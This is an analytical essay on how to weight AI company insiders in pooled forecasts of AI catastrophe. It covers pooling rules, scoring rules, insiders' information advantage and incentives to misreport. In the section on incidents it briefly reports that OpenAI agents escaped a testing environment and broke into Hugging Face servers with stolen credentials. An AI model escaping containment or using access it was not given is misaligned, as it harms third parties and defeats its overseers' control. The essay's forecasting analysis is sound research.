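# Excluding or Down-Weighting AI Company Insiders in Pooled Forecasts of AI Risk

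## The problem and the terms it needs

Forecasts of AI risk estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, including human extinction. Nobody can look up the answer, so research groups ask panels of people and combine their replies into one number. Some of the best-informed panellists work for the companies that build the most advanced AI. They know things the other panellists do not, and they stand to gain or lose depending on the published number. Whoever combines the forecasts has to decide how much weight to give theirs.

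Suppose a regulator asks 20 people, five of whom work at AI companies, for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. The regulator has announced that it will impose new safety requirements on those companies if the combined forecast reaches 5%. A rule like this, which starts a policy action once a forecast crosses a set level, is called a trigger. If all 20 people count equally, the five employees have a quarter of the weight in the average, and by changing their own forecasts they may be able to push it to 5% or keep it below. If the regulator leaves them out, it loses whatever they know.

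The panel is invented, but its numbers are realistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the median expert put it at 0.08%, 1% and 2%. A 5% trigger would therefore equal the median expert's rapid-progress forecast for 2050, so small changes in whose forecasts count can decide whether the trigger is reached.

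MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, offers a real counterpart to the trigger. It notes that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require mitigation. The experts' mean forecasts reached that level for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. However, a million deaths or $100 billion in damage could count as catastrophic in this survey, a much lower bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be compared.

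### Three ways to pool three forecasts

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% for how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. A pool combines several such forecasts into one. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) introduces the task with the example of a governor of Florida who must decide whether to evacuate Miami and wants to know how likely a direct hit is. The governor's meteorologist has several weather models to consult.

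Several forecasts can be combined into a single number in more than one way. For example, three people might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 25%.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of forecasters, here 30% divided by three, or 10%. The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted by size, here 4%. For the log-odds average, each probability p is first converted to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 1 to 99, 1 to 24 and 1 to 3. The natural logarithms of these odds are −4.60, −3.18 and −1.10, and their average is −2.96. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 0.052, and dividing 0.052 by 1.052 gives a probability of 4.9%.

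With a trigger at 5%, the regulator acts on the mean and does nothing on the median or the log-odds average, although the three people have not changed their minds about anything. The rules also respond differently when one person takes a more extreme view:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 4%, 25% | 10% | 4% | 4.9% |
| 1%, 4%, 60% | 21.7% | 4% | 7.9% |
| 0.01%, 4%, 25% | 9.7% | 4% | 1.1% |

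One very high forecast moves the mean a lot and one very low forecast hardly moves it, but either can strongly affect the log-odds average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats this as an advantage of the log-odds average, because a forecaster who gives an event a tiny probability is making a strong claim that barely affects the mean. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which forecasts of 0.1% and 50% have a log-odds average of about 3% and a mean of 25%. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, falls between the mean and the median in its sensitivity to extremes.

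None of these rules is correct in general. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derived the conditions under which each gives the right probability. The mean is right when exactly one of several alternatives applies but it is unclear which, for instance which of two experts has the right model of the world. The log-odds average is right when, among other cases, the forecasters are all repeating the same evidence. If they hold independent pieces of evidence and started from the same prior belief, both rules give forecasts that are too moderate, and the organiser should multiply the odds and correct for the shared prior. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the mean is 55%, the log-odds average is 57% and multiplying the odds gives 63%. A decision-maker with a threshold of 50% would act on any of them, but at a threshold of 5% the choice of rule can change the decision,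 as the three-person example shows.

### What averaging removes

Two kinds of forecast error matter here: bias, which leans consistently in one direction, and noise, which scatters in both directions.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, use a coin to explain the difference between bias and noise. Forecasters state the probability that a fair coin, flipped twice, lands heads both times, which is 25%. A biased forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, and the mean of a hundred forecasters with the same false belief is still 36%. A noisy forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first flip, and says 50% after heads or 0% after tails. Each noisy forecast is off by 25 points, but if many forecasters each hear a different unrelated toss, about half say 50% and half say 0%, so their mean is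 close to 25%.

If n forecasters share a bias b and have independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared error of their mean is b² + σ²/n. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With 25 forecasters, the typical error from noise in the coin example falls from 25 points to 5, but the bias stays at 11 points.

In the coin example, a forecaster who really has seen the first flip also says 50% or 0%, and is right to. The person who heard an irrelevant toss gives the same numbers, and only a run of known outcomes can separate knowledge from noise. Satopää and colleagues write that separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event is "difficult, arguably impossible". An AI company employee whose forecast differs from the rest of the panel's may know something or may simply be wrong, and one forecast is not enough to tell which.

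### Scoring forecasts

Probability forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed for weather forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. (Brier's original version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters who care only about their score do best by reporting what they believe.

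Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 20%, one in five happens. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, worse than the 0.19 for the meteorologists' actual forecasts.

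*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses these tools to measure what averaging does in practice. It applies several pooling rules to forecasts from a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Among forecasters without training, taking the mean a month before the outcome improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information that only some forecasters held. The bias arises because a probability cannot fall below zero, so noise around a small true probability mostly pushes forecasts upward and moves the mean towards 50%. Larger crowds did not remove this bias. The questions concerned events at most six months away, which are very different from human extinction, but the mechanism is arithmetical and should apply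 wherever true probabilities are small. A panel's mean for AI catastrophe could therefore be too high even if nobody on it had an interest in the answer.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a forecaster who works for, or holds a financial stake in, a company that develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Every other forecaster is an outsider. A former engineer who still holds shares in such a company is an insider until she sells them. This definition is workable but rough, since it counts a professor as an outsider even if his laboratory depends on an AI company's grants.

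Insiders share access, chiefly to what Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* describes as commercially relevant or otherwise sensitive information, but their interests differ. A chief executive has to raise money and deal with regulators. An engineer may have most of their family's savings in company stock. A safety researcher may hold the same stock and also have a career that depends on the danger being real. We can infer from the label "insider" that an interest could distort someone's forecasts, but not whether it does or in which direction.

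Two other labels overlap with this one. A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of the question, regardless of employer. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Published figures often combine these groups. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 people from the AI industry and 25 from AI policy, and merged them as "AI experts" in most of their analyses. More than half of that group were industry staff, but not all of those would count as insiders as defined here, because the sample included companies that apply frontier models as well as those that develop them. Readers who see only the figure for "AI experts" cannot separate out the insiders' forecasts.

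### Capability questions and risk questions

How much we can learn about insiders' accuracy depends on what they are forecasting. A capability question is about what AI systems will be able to do, such as what score the best model will reach on a given test by December. The answer is often known within a year or two. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts from a survey about 2025 with what happened by the end of that year.

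A risk question asks about extinction or mass death. If extinction happens, nobody is left to score the forecasts. If the question runs to 2100, the score comes too late to help a regulator now. We learn little even from a risk question that settles early. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said 5% gets 0.0025. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the second forecast was five times the first and only the second reached the trigger.

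Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance to the outcomes people most fear. They suggest asking skilled forecasters to predict the median answer of another skilled team, which gives feedback within days. This tests whether forecasters can predict each other's answers, but it would not penalise a bias that both teams share.

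The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, assuming it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Such a question could resolve soon enough to be useful, though people who forecast it well may not be good at forecasting extinction.

Forecasts of AI risk depend partly on forecasts of AI capability. Suppose, to simplify, that AI progress will be either rapid or slow, and take the median expert's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2050, which are 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely would put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. Someone who has seen enough inside a company to think rapid progress is 60% likely would put it at 3.4%. Inside knowledge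 of what the next models can do changes the probability assigned to rapid progress. It does much less to establish the 5% and the 1%, which depend on how governments, companies and the AI systems themselves behave once the progress has happened.

The little evidence on whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers, including several on AI benchmarks. The correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk was close to zero, and the more accurate forecasters held much the same spread of views on catastrophe as the less accurate ones. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about energy or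 weapons, are a weak basis for a firm conclusion, and the next batch will not resolve until 2030.

### The options

Instead of counting insiders like everyone else, the organiser of a pool can treat them in one of four ways. Exclusion gives their forecasts no weight. Weighting by track record gives each forecaster, insider or outsider, a weight based on their scores on questions whose answers are now known. Discounting without a track record keeps insiders' forecasts in the pool but gives them less weight than outsiders', and the organiser has to choose the size of the discount without relying on past scores. Separate reporting publishes one figure for insiders and another for outsiders.

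## What AI company insiders know that outsiders do not

The argument for counting insiders' forecasts is that insiders have an information advantage, meaning they forecast more accurately because they know facts outsiders cannot see. These facts concern unreleased models, internal tests, training methods, incidents and how a company behaves under pressure, and which ones matter depends on the forecasting question.

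### What employees can see

Access to unreleased models helps insiders most on capability questions that close soon. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. An employee who had used either model had an advantage on any question about the coming year's benchmark scores. Companies now tend to release sooner. Anthropic published test results for its unreleased model Mythos one month after starting to use it internally. According to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026), Google had already given Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners by 1 October 2026. Google released it generally about two weeks later.

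Internal test results can help insiders predict whether their company will soon declare a model dangerous in some respect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. The staff who ran those tests knew the results before anyone outside the company, which would have helped them forecast, for example, whether Google would announce by the end of the year that a model had crossed one of its risk thresholds.

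Knowledge of training methods can help forecast the pace of progress over a year or two. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Companies never publish some of this knowledge. Google declines to name its main sources of new human-written training data, citing safety and security, in its answers to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

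Incidents are most relevant to questions about moderate harm, such as the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Employees may also hear about failures that someone caught in time and outsiders never learned of, and a count of these near misses would help forecasters estimate how often safeguards will fail badly.

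How a company behaves under pressure matters for forecasts with the longest time horizons. Someone who has watched managers respond to evidence that a model misbehaves has some idea of whether they would delay a profitable launch. Redwood Research points out that this behavior isn't strictly secret, but that outsiders find it hard to judge and that lessons from one company may not apply to another.

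No employee sees all of this. Companies restrict information internally, and staff mostly learn about competitors when the public does, although some companies are good at following rumours about their rivals. Redwood Research guesses that a technical employee's access closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. An insider who only holds shares may know no more than that researcher.

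### The estimate of two and a half months

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, estimated the size of insiders' information advantage. He judged that, for learning things that help AI go well, a job at a frontier AI company and the private information that comes with it would be as useful to him as seeing now everything he would know in about two and a half months.

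The figure is Shlegeris's guess. He considered what employees learn in three areas and reached an overall judgement that he says he is not very sure of. He also asked some AI company staff, whose median answer was similar, but this was not a proper survey. He talks to researchers at these companies all the time and hears many of the rumours, so the gap is probably wider for a superforecaster who relies on published papers and the news. He was also estimating how useful the information is for safety work, which may differ from how much it improves a probability forecast.

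He ranked safety practice as the most valuable area: how companies train models to behave well, what problems come up and how staff deal with them. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks outsiders know very little about it. Some employees told him that such information had moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI, while others said it had made little difference. Early knowledge of model capabilities came second. Algorithms and model architecture came last, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind the companies' private ones, which suggests the companies have few important technical secrets.

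Several replies to Redwood Research's essay dispute parts of this. One commenter believes companies have kept many trade secrets, and suggests that downloadable models may keep up because their makers train them on the private models' outputs. The same commenter notes that insiders work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed, which would give them a much longer lead on some questions. Another thinks character training is already fairly open. A third points out that employees who are confident in their own approach may ignore outside research. Insiders also get surprised. Shlegeris recalls that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most people expected, including staff at US companies.

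Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink while competition forces companies to release models quickly, and then perhaps to grow a lot. If one company's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, it would face less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own use. Outsiders would also learn less from products that hide the underlying model behind a finished application. And if progress were much faster, two months of private knowledge would cover more progress. Regulation could reduce the advantage. A California law, SB-53, already requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally.

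### What a lead of months is worth

A lead of two and a half months helps a lot on a question that closes next quarter and very little on one about 2050. As a simple model, suppose a forecaster's typical error grows with the square root of the time left, as it does for a quantity that drifts at random. On a question that closes in T months, an insider with a lead of L months has only T − L months of uncertainty left, so their typical error is √((T − L)/T) times an outsider's. The table gives the reduction in error for Redwood Research's estimate and for a lead of seven months, like the one OpenAI's staff had with GPT-4.

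| Time until the question closes | Reduction with a 2.5-month lead | Reduction with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 100% |
| 1 year | 11% | 35% |
| 4 years | 3% | 8% |
| 24 years | 0.4% | 1% |

The model is crude and leaves out that an insider might learn something about the long-run trend itself, such as a training method that will make progress faster for years. Such knowledge would help more on distant questions than the table shows, but it's also rarer.

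Facts about safety practice are the other exception, because they affect estimates of how dangerous progress would be as well as how soon it will come. The forecaster described earlier gave rapid progress a 20% chance and put the overall risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 1.8%. If an employee with the same forecast learned that managers regularly overrule the safety team, and raised the risk under rapid progress from 5% to 10%, the employee's overall estimate would become 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. An early look at a benchmark score would not justify such a change on its own. But the employee has seen one company at one time, and a forecast for 2050 has to allow for changes of management, new laws and other companies.

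Outsiders can badly misjudge an AI company's prospects even a few months ahead. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* that the odds of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero", citing departures from the laboratory and poor allocation of computing power. By November Google's new Gemini models were back at the top of industry rankings. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of DeepMind in August, said that the laboratory had placed the right bets six or seven months earlier and that they had gradually paid off, according to Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times interview. If so, DeepMind's staff knew about those bets when SemiAnalysis made its forecast. SemiAnalysis had taken the departures as a sign that people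 inside were not excited about the next model, but some of the researchers who left that summer presumably knew about the bets too, so insiders' actions can mislead outsiders as easily as their statements can.

### Conflicting evidence from Google DeepMind

The same interview appears to contradict an earlier statement from Google about whether AI is already speeding up AI research, a question that matters a great deal for AI risk. In its October safety report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Morris reports that in the interview, published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu attributed DeepMind's recent leap in capability and its faster releases to self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop better ones.

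AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. On DeepMind's podcast on 19 November, Kavukcuoglu said that AI agents controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. The agents decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets (Faisal, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, 2026). But Kavukcuoglu also said that a full cycle of self-improvement without human intervention was still far off. Google has not disclosed what share of the computing power the agents control or how much of the recent gains came from automated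 research (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. Suppose that writing code takes 20% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The whole project then takes 82% of the time it used to (80% + 2%), so the laboratory works about 22% faster. Its chief could honestly call that a major factor in releasing models sooner, even if a safety assessor looking for a doubling of speed honestly reported no significant acceleration. It is less likely that the situation changed between October and late November, since Kavukcuoglu said that nothing had changed overnight. Frequent releases are also a poor measure of progress, because the four Gemini 4 models are partly versions of one family tuned for different balances of speed and depth.

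Each statement also suited its audience. Google's finding appears in a chapter on loss of control, where significant acceleration would have been a warning sign. The interview came a month after Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day because investors were wary of its AI spending plans. Outsiders also disagree about what such evidence means. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers of AI research see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as ordinary software tooling.

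An outsider running a pool should ask how likely each statement would be if progress were about to be rapid, and how likely if it were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance DeepMind's chief would credit self-improvement in the rapid case and a 60% chance in the slow case. His interview then multiplies the odds of rapid progress by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises a starting estimate of 20% to 27%. Suppose also that the chance of Google reporting no significant acceleration is 50% in the rapid case and 80% in the slow case. That report multiplies the odds by 0.625, which lowers the estimate to 19%. In the earlier example, the interview alone would raise the estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe from 1.8% to 2.1%, and adding Google's report would return it to 1.8%.

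The organiser could learn more by asking DeepMind's employees a narrower question, such as how much longer the latest model would have taken to develop without AI's help. If several employees gave the same answer because they had all seen the same internal figure, the organiser should count their answers as one piece of evidence.

### What insiders cannot say

An employee who knows the answer may not be free to give it, because companies require staff to keep commercial and security information confidential. A dispute at OpenAI shows how much an employee can risk by talking to outsiders.

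News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three denied this in an open letter a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

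Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI disputes this. According to Chan, the company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details.

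Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right, but either way, an OpenAI employee on a forecasting panel has reason to be careful. A researcher can lose their job for passing on sensitive details if OpenAI's account is correct, or even for communication that seemed to be part of the job if the researchers' account is correct.

Some insiders will therefore decline to take part, and others will give a probability without explaining it. A probability alone can still reflect private knowledge, but pooling it with other forecasts loses most of that information. Suppose 20 people forecast whether any model will reach a certain benchmark score by March. Nineteen outsiders say 30%. The twentieth, an AI company employee who has seen an unreleased model reach that score, says 95%. The mean is 33% and the median is 30%, even though what the employee knows nearly settles the question. If the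 employee could describe the result, the other nineteen would change their forecasts too.

An insider's forecast may itself reveal confidential information. If someone known to work at a particular company gives a 95% chance that a model will soon reach some capability, that suggests the company already has such a model, so a cautious employee might say 40% instead. A panel organiser would record the 40% as an insider's honest opinion, with no way of knowing that the employee had withheld something. A prediction market would let the employee trade on the knowledge without giving reasons, unless the market's or the employer's rules ban insiders from trading.

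## How an interest changes a forecast

An employee who reports 40% instead of 95% to protect a company secret distorts the pooled forecast without wanting to. Employees who want the published forecast to be higher or lower can also distort it.

### Misreporting, motivated belief and selection

An interest can lead to error in three ways. The first is deliberate misreporting, in which a forecaster believes one number and states another. An engineer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 8% might write 0.1% to avoid regulation. The second is motivated belief, in which the forecaster sincerely states a belief that the interest has shaped. An engineer who would hate to think that their work endangers people may look harder for flaws in the arguments for danger than in the arguments against it, and end up believing the chance is 3%. The third is selection. People who already expect fast progress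 are more likely to join AI companies, so insiders would forecast faster progress than outsiders even if they were all honest and their jobs had no effect on their views.

Selection distorts the outsiders' forecasts too. Suppose ten equally well-informed researchers put the chance of rapid AI progress at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%, with a mean of 27.5%. The four with the highest forecasts take jobs at AI companies. The insiders' mean is now 42.5% and the outsiders' mean is 17.5%, although nobody has changed their forecast. If selection were the only problem, a pool without insiders would be ten percentage points too low.

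*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) considers the same three explanations for why investment banks' analysts overrate companies that their banks have just taken public. The analysts may be protecting the bank's relationship with its client. They may sincerely take an "inside view", seeing the client as a special case and forgetting how similar companies have usually done. Or the bank may have won the client's business because it valued the company more highly than other banks did. AI company staff could take the inside view if they judge their safety plan on its details and never ask how often such plans fail elsewhere.

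The remedy depends on the source of the error. Paying for accuracy can discourage misreporting, but it won't change a motivated belief, because the forecaster already thinks the number is accurate. Feedback on past forecasts might change it. An organiser could test for selection by comparing people's forecasts from before and after they joined a company. If selection were the only effect, joining wouldn't change their forecasts.

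### The direction of the distortion

An interest can push a forecast up or down. AI companies benefit from high forecasts of AI capability when they raise money and recruit, since investors and ambitious researchers want to back the company that will build the most powerful systems. Companies that fear regulation benefit from low forecasts of risk, while safety researchers may benefit from high ones. A large company might also welcome a high risk forecast if it expected the resulting rules to hurt its smaller rivals more.

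These distortions can largely offset each other in the overall forecast. A chief executive might share the beliefs of the forecaster who put the overall risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 1.8%, but tell investors that rapid progress is 60% likely, not 20%, and tell regulators that the risk under rapid progress is 2%, not 5%. With the risk under slow progress still at 1%, these statements imply an overall risk of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 1%, or 1.6%. An organiser who asked only for the overall risk would notice almost nothing, although one of the executive's numbers is three times what the executive believes and another is less than half.

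Outsiders can have career interests too. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might later hire them. The analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for possible future employers, and their last was relatively pessimistic. A low final forecast also helps the bank, because its earnings can more easily beat expectations. The analysts did not do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them, and analysts with more biased forecasts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. An outsider such as a doctoral student who hopes to work for an AI company has a similar incentive.

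### Five insiders on a panel of 20

To see how far insiders can move a pool, suppose the 15 outsiders on the regulator's panel put the chance of catastrophe at 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12%. The five insiders honestly believe it is 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8%. The trigger is again 5%.

| What the insiders do | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
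| Report half of what they believe | 5.05% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| All report 0.1% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| All report 30% | 11.8% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Take no part | 5.7% | 5.0% | 5.05% |

All three pools stay above the 5% trigger if the insiders report honestly. They also stay above it if the insiders are excluded, though the median and the log-odds average only just do. If all five insiders report 0.1%, every pool falls below 5%, and the log-odds average falls furthest. The log-odds average drops to 4.2% even if only the insider who believes 8% reports 0.1% and the other four are honest. The mean and the median fall below 5% only if at least three insiders report 0.1%. If all five do, dropping the two highest and two lowest forecasts before averaging still gives a mean of only 4.0%.

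The median resists extreme reports, but a moderate bias that several people share can still shift it. If the insiders halve their forecasts, the median falls to 4.0%, the same as if they all reported 0.1%. Motivated belief could easily produce errors of this size without anyone lying or coordinating, and a forecast of 3% would not look suspicious.

### What misreporting costs

An organiser can try to discourage misreporting by paying forecasters according to their scores. Under the Brier score, an insider who believes the probability is 8% but reports 0.1% should expect a score worse by (0.08 − 0.001)², or 0.0062 points, than if they had reported 8%. At $1,000 a point, they would expect to lose about $6 by misreporting.

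The expected cost is low because the misreport usually pays. The insider estimates a 92% chance that no catastrophe happens, in which case reporting 0.1% earns $6.40 more than reporting 8%. If the catastrophe does happen, reporting 0.1% earns $152 less.

The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Here the misreport lowers the expected score by 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.001) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.999), or about 0.27 units, which is $275 at the same rate. But the insider would earn $82 more by misreporting if no catastrophe happened, and only the loss of $4,382 after a catastrophe deters the misreport. On a question about extinction, nobody would be left to collect that money, so under both scores the insider gains by misreporting in every case in which anyone gets paid.

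The insider may have far more at stake outside the panel. An engineer with $1 million in company shares would lose $10,000 if new safety requirements lowered the share price by 1%. An engineer who cared only about money would expect to gain by misreporting under the Brier score if this had more than a 0.06% chance of preventing the requirements, and under the logarithmic score if the chance was above about 3%. If the engineer were sure that the misreport would succeed, the organiser would have to pay $1.6 million per Brier point to make honesty more profitable. Many insiders would be honest anyway, but mostly for reasons other than the payments.

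When a forecast can trigger regulation, even a forecaster with no outside stake can have a reason to misreport. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that scoring rules which normally reward honesty can reward manipulation when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 8% without new requirements and 2% with them, and the regulator imposes them if one forecaster reports 5% or more. No forecast can match the resulting risk, because reporting 8% triggers the requirements and lowers the risk to 2%, while reporting 2% leaves it at 8%. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting exactly 5%, the closest forecast to 2% that still makes the regulator act. The regulator could avoid this by asking how likely a catastrophe is if it imposes no new requirements, but it could then score the answers only if it didn't act.

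### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes how to pay a forecaster who cares about the decision the forecast will inform. In one example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in a park but will rent a banquet hall instead if the chance of rain is above some threshold. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor rents it, so an ordinary scoring rule may not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain.

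Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster the ordinary score minus the forecaster's gain from the decision. Apart from the score, the forecaster then earns the same from either decision, and does best by being honest. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. To get the AI company engineer to be honest, the regulator would have to make up the $10,000 loss whenever it imposed the requirements, or take $10,000 from the engineer whenever it didn't. Few governments would want to defend compensating the engineer, and the engineer would probably refuse to join a panel that could take the $10,000.

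The regulator also has to know the size of the stake. If it underestimates the engineer's loss by $100, the engineer still gains $100 by preventing the requirements. With a Brier payment of $1,000 per Brier point, the engineer could move the forecast by up to √(100/1,000), or 32 percentage points, without losing money overall. That is too much when the dispute is about whether a risk is 4% or 8%. To limit the misreport to one percentage point, the regulator would have to pay $1 million per Brier point.

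Boutilier notes that insiders are most tempted to misreport when their honest forecast is close to the threshold, where a wrong decision does the decision-maker little harm. The harm is small only if the regulator has set the threshold at the level of risk where acting and not acting are about equally good. Keeping the threshold secret weakens the incentive to misreport, but doesn't remove it for an insider who can guess roughly where the threshold lies.

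A prediction market changes the problem because traders can respond to each other. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, models a market with two traders who each know something about the coming flu season. The first trader, for example a vaccine manufacturer, profits outside the market if the final price is high, because the government will then buy more vaccine. If the second trader knows exactly how large this outside profit is, the final price can still reflect everything both of them know. The manufacturer makes a trade so costly that it would not be worth making with different information, so the second trader can infer what the manufacturer knows. If the second trader is unsure whether the outside profit exists, and it would be large, that inference is no longer reliable and the market loses information. An organiser can usually find out who employs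 a panellist, but not how many shares they own or which job they want next.

Attempts to manipulate markets have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market in which half the traders earned extra money from high prices. These traders tried to push prices up, but the market stayed accurate because the other traders knew about the manipulators and were willing to trade at lower prices. But *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) cites an empirical study in which manipulated prices persisted for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little trading. A forecasting panel lacks the correction that trading can provide, because an outsider who sees an implausible forecast of 0.1% can't bet against it.

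### When talk is free

A penalty of $6 is close to no penalty, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a biased adviser reveals when there is no penalty for misreporting. In its model, a sender knows the value of some quantity, and a receiver acts on the sender's message. The two would prefer different actions. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the value lies in.

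Suppose a company's internal evidence of danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the evidence. An employee has seen the evidence and always prefers rules 10 points looser than the regulator would want. If the regulator took exact numbers at face value, an employee who had seen 60 would report 50. A regulator who expected this would add 10 to every report, so the employee would subtract 20, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

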